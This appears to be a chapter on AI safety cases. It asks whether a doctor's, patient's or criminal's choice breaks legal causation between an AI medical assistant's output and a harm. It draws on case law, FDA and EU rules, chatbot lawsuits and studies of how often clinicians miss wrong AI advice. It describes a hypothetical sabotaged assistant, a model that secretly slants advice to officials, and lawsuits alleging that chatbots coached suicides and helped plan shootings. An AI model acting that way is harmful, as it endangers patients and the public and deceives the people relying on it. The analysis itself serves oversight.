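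The classic account of the second step is *Causation in the Law* (1959) by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Moore explains it in three stages. First, a cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, or a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for it. Second, of these conditions, only free and informed human actions and abnormal coincidences count as causes, and the rest are background. Third, such an action causes a harm only if no other free action or coincidence comes between it and the harm. If one does, the earlier action becomes background too.

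In criminal law, a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" by a second person normally relieves the first of responsibility, provided that the second person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. This rule comes from Hart and Honoré, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quoted it with approval, as reproduced in the legal blog post *Causing trouble* (2007). *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester, 2017) describes a Kentucky case from 1910 in which a man's cigar ignited petrol that had spilled through a town. The court held that the party responsible for the spill would escape liability for the fire if the man had started it deliberately. Moore likewise lists great culpability among the conditions for an intervening act, which usually means intention and sometimes recklessness, but negligence is not enough. A doctor who carelessly approves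 a wrong dose would therefore not normally break the causal chain.

The House of Lords applied the rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a dose of heroin for Marco Bosque and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because Bosque was a fully informed and responsible adult who chose to inject himself. They held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter in such a case. They also overruled two earlier decisions, including one in which the defendant had held a belt around the user's arm during the injection.

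Bosque knew that the syringe contained heroin, and he took a risk. He clearly did not have to know that he would die to count as informed. A company could display a notice that answers may be wrong and argue that anyone who follows an answer likewise accepts the risk. But a patient who knows that some answers are wrong does not therefore know whether a particular answer is wrong.

The patient is more like someone who picks up a mislabelled syringe. The Lords named deception and mistake among the exceptions to the rule, along with youth, vulnerability, duress and necessity.

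Even where the rule applies, someone who encouraged or helped can be guilty as an accomplice without having caused the crime. The Lords quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who argued that criminal law needed separate rules for accomplices because another person's free choice breaks the causal link between their help and the crime. Kennedy was not liable as an accomplice either, but only because injecting heroin is not itself a crime in the United Kingdom. *Causing trouble* warns that the result could differ in countries where using the drug is an offence, and Simester notes that Scottish law takes a different approach.

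### Impaired judgment and innocent agents

Thomas Corr's case shows how much depends on the state of the person making the decision. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Suicide After Accident At Work*, a metal panel hit Corr on the head at work and left him with severe headaches, unsteadiness and trouble sleeping. He became depressed and killed himself in 2002, six years after the accident. His employer, IBC Vehicles, admitted liability for the accident but denied responsibility for the suicide.

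In 2008 the House of Lords held the company responsible for the death as well. Lord Bingham based the intervening-act rule on fairness. According to a summary of *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*, his example of a new cause was a "voluntary, informed decision" by a victim who is an adult of sound mind. Corr's decision did not qualify. The law firm Thompsons reports that he was not insane, but was not fully responsible for his actions and would not have acted as he did without the injury. His widow did not have to show that suicide was foreseeable, because severe depression was. Some judges thought compensation might be reduced in certain such cases, so civil courts can also divide responsibility.

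IBC tried to rely on a judgment that its own negligence had damaged. A similar case could arise from medical advice. If the man in the bromide case had refused treatment because of his delusion about his neighbour, his refusal would have been much more like Corr's decision than Bosque's.

Criminal law goes further when someone deliberately uses a person who does not know what is going on. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, courts treat the person behind the plan as having done the act directly. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse laudanum and described it as medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder.

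Suppose an attacker tampers with the medical assistant so that it recommends a fatal dose for a particular patient. A doctor who prescribes that dose in good faith is the attacker's innocent agent, and the doctor's decision does not break the causal chain. The doctrine applies only if the first actor has a guilty mind, so it would not make the company guilty of a crime merely because its model made a mistake. But it shows why a human decision is a poor reason to exclude sabotage from a safety case. Officials who act on advice that a model has secretly slanted are in the same position as the nurse's son, although no court can try the model.

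### Medical errors

Some of the leading cases on intervening acts concern doctors, which makes them tempting precedents for a medical AI assistant. Simester contrasts two stabbings. In the first, *R v Jordan* (1956), the victim died eight days after entering hospital, by which time his wound had substantially healed. The hospital had given him a drug he was known not to tolerate and too much intravenous fluid. Because the treatment was "palpably wrong" and the wound played no part in the medical explanation of his death, the attacker had not caused it.

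In *R v Smith* (1959), Smith stabbed a man with a bayonet and pierced his lung. The man's helpers dropped him twice on the way to the medical station, where the medical officer failed to see how serious the injury was and gave treatment that very likely reduced his chance of survival. The court upheld Smith's murder conviction. Because the man was still bleeding from the wound when he died, the wound was an "operating" cause of death, and the doctor's mistakes could only be an additional cause.

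*R v Cheshire* (1991) narrowed the *Jordan* exception again. The victim's gunshot wounds no longer threatened his life when he died from a tracheotomy complication that his doctors had failed to recognise. The Court of Appeal still upheld the murder conviction. Negligent treatment relieves the attacker of liability for the death only if it is so independent of the attack, and so powerful a cause of death, that the attacker's contribution becomes insignificant. The exception now covers extraordinary medical errors but not ordinary negligence.

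*Jordan* would help a company only if the doctor's mistake were independent of the assistant's. If a doctor copies a tenfold overdose from the assistant's plan, the assistant's mistake still contributes to the harm when the patient takes the drug, much as Smith's victim was still bleeding. If the assistant recommends the right dose and the doctor mistypes it, the mistake is the doctor's own. The comparison is limited because these were murder trials in which the first actor had attacked someone. A court dividing a loss between a software company and a hospital might well be more sympathetic to the company than judges were to Smith.

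### Acts that someone should have guarded against

The first party may remain liable even after another person's free and deliberate act if it was supposed to prevent that act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers were supervising seven boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, on an island. The officers went to bed, and the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. Nobody had forced or deceived them. The House of Lords still held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers were there to prevent this kind of escape. Lord Reid added that the first party remains liable only if the human act was at least very likely.

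*Stansbie v Troman* (1948), which Simester cites, applies the same idea to a decorator who left a client's front door unlocked for two hours. A thief walked in, and the decorator had to pay for the stolen goods. The officers had custody of the boys, and the decorator was looking after the house. English law imposes no general duty to stop strangers from harming one another, so a poisoner's victim would first have to show that the company had a comparable responsibility.

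Criminal and civil courts can disagree about the same events. Simester imagines an attacker who leaves a man unconscious in a dangerous part of the city, aware that a rival gang might find him. A gang member finds him and shoots him dead. In criminal law the attacker has not killed the man, however predictable the shooting was, but in a civil claim the attacker would typically be liable for the death. So anyone who writes that a user's choice "breaks the causal chain" should at least say which branch of law they mean.

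American civil law relies more on foreseeability. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many US courts follow, limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Open Casebook). Section 34 applies the same limit when another person's independent act also contributes to the harm, so that person's free choice doesn't by itself end the first actor's liability. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) describes a lower court's version of this rule, under which even a deliberate crime doesn't break the chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risk.

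Whether a death falls within the risk that made an act careless depends on how that risk is described. Moore's encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who drops a can of nitroglycerin, which is careless because the can might explode. If the can instead cuts a person's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside that risk. Similarly, if the company's only carelessness was failing to test whether the assistant gets doses right, a death caused by a poisoner who used a correct answer falls outside the risk of wrong doses. If the company was careless because it ignored obvious requests for help with poisoning, the same death falls within the risk created by ignoring them.

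### Four questions about the medical assistant

These cases suggest four questions about any human act between an output and a harm. The table applies them to the doctor, the patient and the poisoner. The last row assumes that the company was at fault, since otherwise it would have no liability for an intervening act to end.

| Question | Doctor approves a tenfold overdose | Patient follows wrong advice | Poisoner uses an accurate answer |
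|---|---|---|---|
| Was the act voluntary? | Yes, if the doctor had a real chance to refuse | Usually, though illness may impair judgment | Yes |
| Was it informed? | No, the doctor did not know of the error | No | Yes |
| Was it foreseeable? | Yes, doctors miss some errors | Yes, people ask for advice in order to follow it | Yes, if the public has access |
| Was it the risk to be guarded against? | Yes, if the fault lay in letting wrong doses through | Yes | Only if the company had a duty to prevent misuse |
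| Likely effect on the company's liability | Probably continues, perhaps shared with the doctor | Probably continues | Probably ends for homicide, open in a civil claim |

The answer about what the doctor knew causes trouble for a common way of combining the causal-break claim and the filter claim. A company might reason that if the doctor catches the error, nobody gets hurt, and if the doctor misses it, the harm is the doctor's doing. But a doctor who honestly misses an error has not made an informed decision to accept it. The filter has failed in just the way that stops the doctor's act from counting as free, deliberate and informed. The fallback works better for a doctor who notices the overdose and prescribes it anyway, which is presumably very rare. (Some claims also fall under special rules, such as the learned intermediary rule for warnings about drugs.)

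Whether an event is foreseeable depends on whose knowledge counts. Simester discusses a New Zealand case in which a man knocked a woman unconscious and left her on a beach below the high-water mark, where she drowned. The tide was not extraordinary, so he had caused her death, though a freak wave might have broken the causal chain. Simester then asks what would follow if the attacker came from a city and knew nothing about tides, while everyone in the village expected an exceptionally high one that evening. A company with records of millions of conversations is in the villagers' position, because it can see that some patients double their dose after a certain kind of answer, even if no individual doctor has met such a patient.

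A good safety case may also weaken the company's claim that a human decision broke the causal chain. The company has to list the ways people could misuse the assistant or misread its answers, and it can hardly argue later that these were unforeseeable. But omitting a foreseeable hazard would make the safety case worse, and a court could still find that the company should have foreseen the harm.

### Whether a free choice really cuts causation

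Moore denies that a free choice ever interrupts causation. People choose for reasons, and he follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in regarding reasons as causes. A decision is thus an effect of earlier events as well as a cause of later ones, so it can't break the connection between them.

Moore proposes partly replacing the distinction between intervening and other causes with the idea that causation weakens as it passes through more events. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, agrees that the distinction is not real but argues that the replacement fails. Specific kinds of events, such as weddings, can be counted, but events in general cannot, because every event divides into smaller ones. She also notes that New Zealand law recognises harmful effects of government policies going back to 1840. In Moore's own example, a tram driver speeds early in a journey and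 so reaches a spot just as a tree falls there and injures a passenger, and Moore considers the speeding too remote a cause. Beebee thinks no single measure could let causation last for 170 years in one case and end within about an hour in the other.

Hart and Honoré can answer Moore without claiming that anything is missing from the physical sequence. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the metaphor of a "break" comes from the way people explain events, by pointing to something abnormal or to a deliberate act. Honoré also argued that limiting responsibility in this way protects people's sense of who they are. Without such a limit, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible.

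Simester defends the rule differently. He accepts that choices have causes, but denies that the first actor normally controls another person's choice. He compares the first actor to someone who drops a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream and can't control which of two channels it enters. He concedes that free choices can still be foreseeable, so the analogy alone does not justify the rule. He therefore also relies on a principle of personal control, which holds that nobody should be able to make someone else guilty of a crime through their own deliberate choice. This principle would explain why the rule is stronger in criminal law, where a conviction labels a particular person, than in civil law.

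I find the reply convincing as a defence of the legal rule.

 

However, it gives a safety case little support, because it defends the rule as a fair way to assign responsibility without implying that a person's decision makes the harm less likely. In Simester's stream example, it is also easier to predict what will happen to many balls than to one. Similarly, a trial can estimate how many doctors out of a thousand will miss an overdose, even though nobody can say which doctor will miss the next one.

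### Liability after the event and risk before it

Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, describes a court's reasoning as a search backwards from an injury that has already happened. The search stops once all the responsibility has been assigned to nearer causes. On this view, courts disregard remote causes because no responsibility is left to assign to them, even though they may have contributed to the injury as much as anyone thought.

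A safety case works forward from the system to harms that have not happened yet. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two uses of the word "cause". People assigning responsibility select one condition out of many, whereas people predicting an outcome need the whole set of conditions that would produce it. In a prediction, a doctor's decision is just one of those conditions, with some probability of going wrong.

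Suppose that doctors receive 100,000 treatment plans a year from the assistant, that one plan in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, and that the doctors read every plan but miss 10% of these errors. The expected number of patients who are prescribed a dangerous dose is

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 10.

The number is 10 whether the courts hold the doctors or the company solely liable, because liability is not part of the calculation. Foreseeability can't replace the missing numbers either. A court may find a mistake foreseeable whether doctors make it in 2% of cases or in 40%, but the expected harm differs by a factor of 20.

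The law sometimes makes a party liable for harm it did not cause. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and an insurer for a fire, because each bears the risk of harm that someone or something else causes. A hospital could agree by contract to accept liability for every error its doctors let through, but the expected number of those errors would still be 10.

Liability can reduce harm indirectly, by changing how people behave. Moore describes a school of legal economists who would place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If doctors knew that they alone would answer for a wrong dose, they might check more carefully and miss only 5% of the errors. But a company that no longer had to pay might test its assistant less, and the share of plans with a dangerous dose could rise to two in 1,000. The expected number would then be

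100,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 10,

exactly as before. A company that wants credit for these incentives has to measure both the error rate and the miss rate under the liability rule that actually applies.

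## How courts and regulators treat people who act on machine output

Under the learned intermediary rule in American drug law, the maker of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides for the patient. The rule is a very favorable precedent for a company that sells an AI medical assistant to hospitals, because it concerns professionals acting in good faith rather than people who intend harm. But courts have denied companies this protection when no professional made the decision, and regulators who deal with software have set their own conditions.

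### Why a drug maker may warn only the doctor

In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a US federal appeals court explained that a prescribing doctor knows both the drug and the patient, and so can judge whether the drug suits that patient. Courts have given other reasons for letting manufacturers warn doctors instead of patients. Manufacturers used to have no practical way to reach patients, the information is technical, and a warning sent straight to the patient might undermine the doctor's advice.

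Wyeth nevertheless lost the case over Anita Reyes, who developed polio after a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave her an oral polio vaccine when she was eight months old. No doctor had considered whether the vaccine suited her. The court held that the company should have made sure a warning reached her parents, because nobody at such a clinic made the individual judgment that the rule depends on. The American Law Institute generalized this point in its 1998 Restatement of product liability law, under which a manufacturer must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health-care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

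*Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999) went further. Wyeth had advertised its contraceptive implant, Norplant, directly to women. The plaintiffs said it had not warned them adequately about side effects, including pain and scarring from the implant's removal. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that markets a prescription drug to consumers can't use the rule to escape its own duty to warn them. Most of the reasons for the rule no longer applied, since Wyeth could reach patients and had tried to influence their choice. The court also rejected the argument that the doctor's part in prescribing necessarily broke the chain of causation. *Perez* remains a minority view, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt a similar exception in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012).

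A patient who sues over a poor warning must also show that a better one would have made a difference. In many states this means showing that the doctor would have acted differently. The claim can therefore fail if the doctor admits never reading the manufacturer's warnings, even though the patient then got no benefit from them. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), California's Supreme Court held that a patient can also succeed by showing that the doctor would have told the patient about the stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment.

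Courts have not settled whether the rule extends to AI software. If it does, the content of the warning will matter a great deal. When a drug label states that one patient in 1,000 suffers liver damage, a doctor can reasonably decide that the benefit outweighs the risk. But no doctor would decide that the benefit of a treatment plan outweighs a tenfold overdose, so a warning about such errors is useful only if it helps the doctor find them. A doctor who has read that the assistant often gets doses wrong for small children knows what to look up, unlike one who has read only that answers may contain errors.

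### When the FDA leaves software to the clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
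3. It supports a health-care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them.

Congress gave credit for human review by exempting this software from regulation partly because a clinician can check it. That credit doesn't extend to patients. If the company offers the medical assistant to people at home, the third condition fails, even if they get the same answers a doctor would.

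The FDA's guidance on the fourth condition recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, how it arrives at its recommendations, and which data and clinical studies support it. The clinician should also be able to see when relevant information about a patient is missing. All this takes time to read, so software for urgent decisions generally falls outside the exemption.

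The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally did not qualify, and the agency cited automation bias as a concern. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. That seems reasonable where a guideline leaves only one choice. But the doctor often needs to check whether there is only one appropriate option, and a doctor who sees a single option has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

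The exemption depends on what the developer designs and intends the software to do. Nobody has to show how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. Doctors at one hospital might check every plan from an exempt assistant, while doctors at another sign the same plans unread. A safety case could fairly cite the exemption's conditions to show that doctors have the means to check the plans, but it would need a trial to show that they actually check them.

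### When a score counts as the decision

European judges have been more sceptical of a human who makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

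EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly. In its December 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's action counted as a decision, because applicants could not get an explanation from SCHUFA and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated.

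Under the judgment, the human's role depends on what the human does in practice, which a bank's written procedure can't establish. The judgment does not ban credit scores or settle who must pay when a score is wrong. The law allows automated decisions in some circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether an exception applied.

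A safety case could borrow that approach, but it would need a better measure than how often people follow the output. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 scores, of which 50 are wrong. Staff at the first bank reject only the 50 wrong scores, while staff at the second reject 50 correct scores and accept all the wrong ones. Both groups follow the output 95% of the time. A high agreement rate is therefore a reason to look more closely, but only the miss rate, the share of wrong scores that staff accept, can show whether they catch errors.

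Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article mentions this bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, so legislators clearly did not think that leaving the decision to a human was enough to make such advice safe. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

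Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer who lacks these may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A medical assistant that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Until then, a developer can use the article as a checklist but can't cite it as an enforced legal requirement. Even compliance wouldn't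 establish the miss rate, because a doctor can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong dose.

A separate EU product liability law covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer's liability under this law does not shrink merely because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a defective assistant recommends an overdose and a careless doctor approves it, the patient can claim the full loss from the manufacturer, though a court may reduce the amount if the patient was also at fault. This rule directly contradicts the causal-break claim, at least for defective products and careless professionals.

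### Lawsuits over suicides and medical advice

People usually use consumer chatbots without a professional involved, so the only human act a defendant can point to is the user's own. Families and victims have sued several companies, but by early December 2026 no court had decided whether a chatbot caused a death in *Garcia*, *Raine*, or the suits over shootings in Florida and British Columbia.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024. His mother alleges that Character.AI's chatbots drew him into a world that he no longer wanted to live outside. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, he died moments after telling a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home right now". The companies asked the court to dismiss the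 case on several grounds, including that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia* continue, including the wrongful death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She found that the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* adds that she dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google remained in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that the company played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any finding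 about causation, so *Garcia* does not show that courts hold chatbot companies responsible for suicides.

The human act is a much larger part of the defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people close to him and became his suicide coach, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI replied in November with two arguments about causation.

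One argument is that the death would have happened anyway. OpenAI stated that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It pointed to suicidal thoughts that Raine had described having for several years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Evidence could in principle test this claim about how much the model added to an existing risk.

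The other argument is about responsibility. In a filing quoted by Lawler (2025) in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, OpenAI blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company cited terms that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. This argument comes closer to claiming that the user's act broke the chain of causation. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

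OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. This supports its position that its safeguards existed and operated. But it also makes the word "unforeseeable" harder to defend, because such repeated responses to signs of suicidal intent are evidence that OpenAI expected these conversations. In a safety case, the figure would show only how often the safeguard operated, and in this instance the safeguard did not prevent the harm.

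California has since coordinated *Raine* with similar cases. The order sends suits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model from several counties to San Francisco, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 such suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 2026. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not carelessness. A ruling either way would change what the families must prove, but it would not settle whether the conversations caused the deaths.

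A suit from October 2026 is much closer to the case of the patient at home. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. If that is true, her decision was no better informed than that patient's, and a claim that it broke the causal chain would be weak for the same reason.

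### Lawsuits over shootings

The intervening-act argument should be strongest in the shooting cases, where the person who acted on the output allegedly meant to kill. Two people died in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on the place, the time and the weapon (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued in May 2026. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a plan for imminent harm (PBS News, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Ikner had pleaded not guilty, so his own role in the shooting was also still only alleged.

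OpenAI replied publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. The first point is an argument about uplift, but public availability does not settle it, because a chatbot can save a user the work of finding and combining scattered facts.

The company has also relied on other grounds in court. In September 2026 it asked a federal judge to dismiss one of the Florida suits, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October a widow told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company. Neither dispute is about whether the gunman's choice broke the causal chain. A company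 with no duty to warn can win even if a warning would certainly have prevented the attack, and a court that accepts a free-speech defence may never rule on causation.

Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation and sued OpenAI. Two further complaints by individuals, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), begin by quoting his remark that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". The remark is weak evidence that the company caused any harm, since an accomplice can be guilty of murder without having caused the death.

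The British Columbia suits turn almost entirely on what OpenAI knew. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs' account, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) sets out, runs as follows:

1. About eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for gun violence and attack planning.
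2. An internal safety team reviewed the chats and recommended referring them to the police.
3. Company leaders vetoed the referral and deactivated the account.
4. Van Rootselaar opened another account and later carried out the attack.

OpenAI has admitted that it banned the account over its contents, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure to report it. The company denies that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the suits blame for the veto, had any part in the original decision. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a report would have led the police to prevent the shooting.

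Victims and families have filed 37 claims against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and British Columbia sued in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they raise questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A dismissal on that ground would decide which court should hear the cases but would not settle any question about cause or duty.

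American courts sometimes require people to guard against someone else's violence. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would need a court to recognise a comparable relationship between a chatbot company and its user. OpenAI can reply that it has hundreds of millions of users and treats none of them as patients. The case for a duty is much stronger when staff have read and reported an account than when nobody has examined it.

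In court, a company's knowledge of one hazard may not count as knowledge of another. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over a murder-suicide while a related state case went ahead. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. His reasoning suggests that a company should record what it knows about each hazard separately, as a good safety case requires.

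*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims over such violence will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. That seems right for claims that reach trial. Many may end earlier because the court finds no duty of care, a free-speech defense succeeds or the parties settle, and those outcomes would be weak evidence of how dangerous the product is.

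### Conditions a safety case can borrow

These rules and cases help predict who will pay, but they also give a safety case writer conditions, each testable with evidence, that the person between the AI output and the harm should meet. The Tumbler Ridge allegations add a condition that the others omit, which is that reviewers need the authority to act. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and recommended a response but could not carry it out themselves. A company that counted only how often its staff spotted dangerous accounts would have recorded this as a success.

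| Condition | Source | Evidence for the medical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows the specific hazard | Learned intermediary rule | A test of whether doctors know which errors the assistant tends to make |
| The person makes an individual judgment | *Reyes* | The share of plans that doctors open and compare with the patient's record |
| The person can check the basis of the output in time | FDA test | A trial under ordinary ward conditions, with ordinary time limits |
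| The output does not settle the decision in practice | SCHUFA | Rejection rates for correct and wrong plans, reported separately |
| The person has competence, training, authority and support | AI Act | Training records, and examples of doctors who rejected plans without penalty |
| Somebody acts when the person raises a concern | Tumbler Ridge allegations | What happened after each report, and how long it took |

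Even with good results for all six in hospitals, a safety case could claim no credit for human review where patients use the assistant without a doctor. *Perez* is the legal parallel. Under that ruling, a drug maker that advertises to the public in New Jersey can no longer rely on the doctor's role to excuse its failure to warn patients.

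## How often people stop wrong AI output

A safety case can't claim credit for a doctor's review without a figure for the miss rate, even if the doctor meets every condition that courts and regulators set. In published experiments, trained physicians followed or repeated wrong AI advice from about a quarter to about four-fifths of the time. Reviewers did better when they could quickly check each answer against a source.

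### The number a filter claim needs

Suppose that doctors working alone choose the right treatment in 90% of cases. With an AI assistant, they choose correctly in 98% of the cases where its advice is right and in 20% of the cases where its advice is wrong, and 5% of its advice is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 94%.

Patients are better off on average, so the hospital has a good reason to use the assistant, but the doctors let through 80% of its errors. If the assistant improves until only 1% of its advice is wrong, and the doctors stop checking altogether, overall accuracy rises to about 97% even though the doctors no longer catch any errors. So average accuracy can't support a claim that people catch an AI system's mistakes, even when it supports a decision to introduce the system.

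The miss rate is easier to interpret when compared with the error rate of similar people who handle the same cases without AI. If doctors working alone would get 75% of those cases wrong, the cases are hard and the assistant has changed little. If they would get only 10% wrong, most of the misses happen because the doctors saw the assistant's answer. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong AI output overreliance, and the tendency behind it automation bias. Either way, a safety case has to use the full miss rate, but the comparison helps show whether the hospital needs more expert doctors or a different way of presenting the answers.

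Approval rates don't measure how often people stop wrong AI output, as the example of the two banks showed, and neither does people's stated trust in a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude. They point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A doctor who distrusts the assistant may still accept its plan at the end of a long shift.

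Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between suspecting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which studies often treat as the same thing. Nearly all the studies they review measure whether people act on an answer, and few directly measure whether people suspect or check it. In one of these studies, people choosing a car reported a more satisfying search with a language model even when their decisions were less accurate. A survey in which doctors say they always double-check the assistant would therefore be weak evidence for a filter claim.

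### Doctors who received wrong advice

Much of the earlier research measured whether AI helps people on average. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, so the physicians evidently failed to use a lot of good advice. Neither result shows how often people accept bad advice, so neither gives a miss rate.

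A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues came closer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw for each a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

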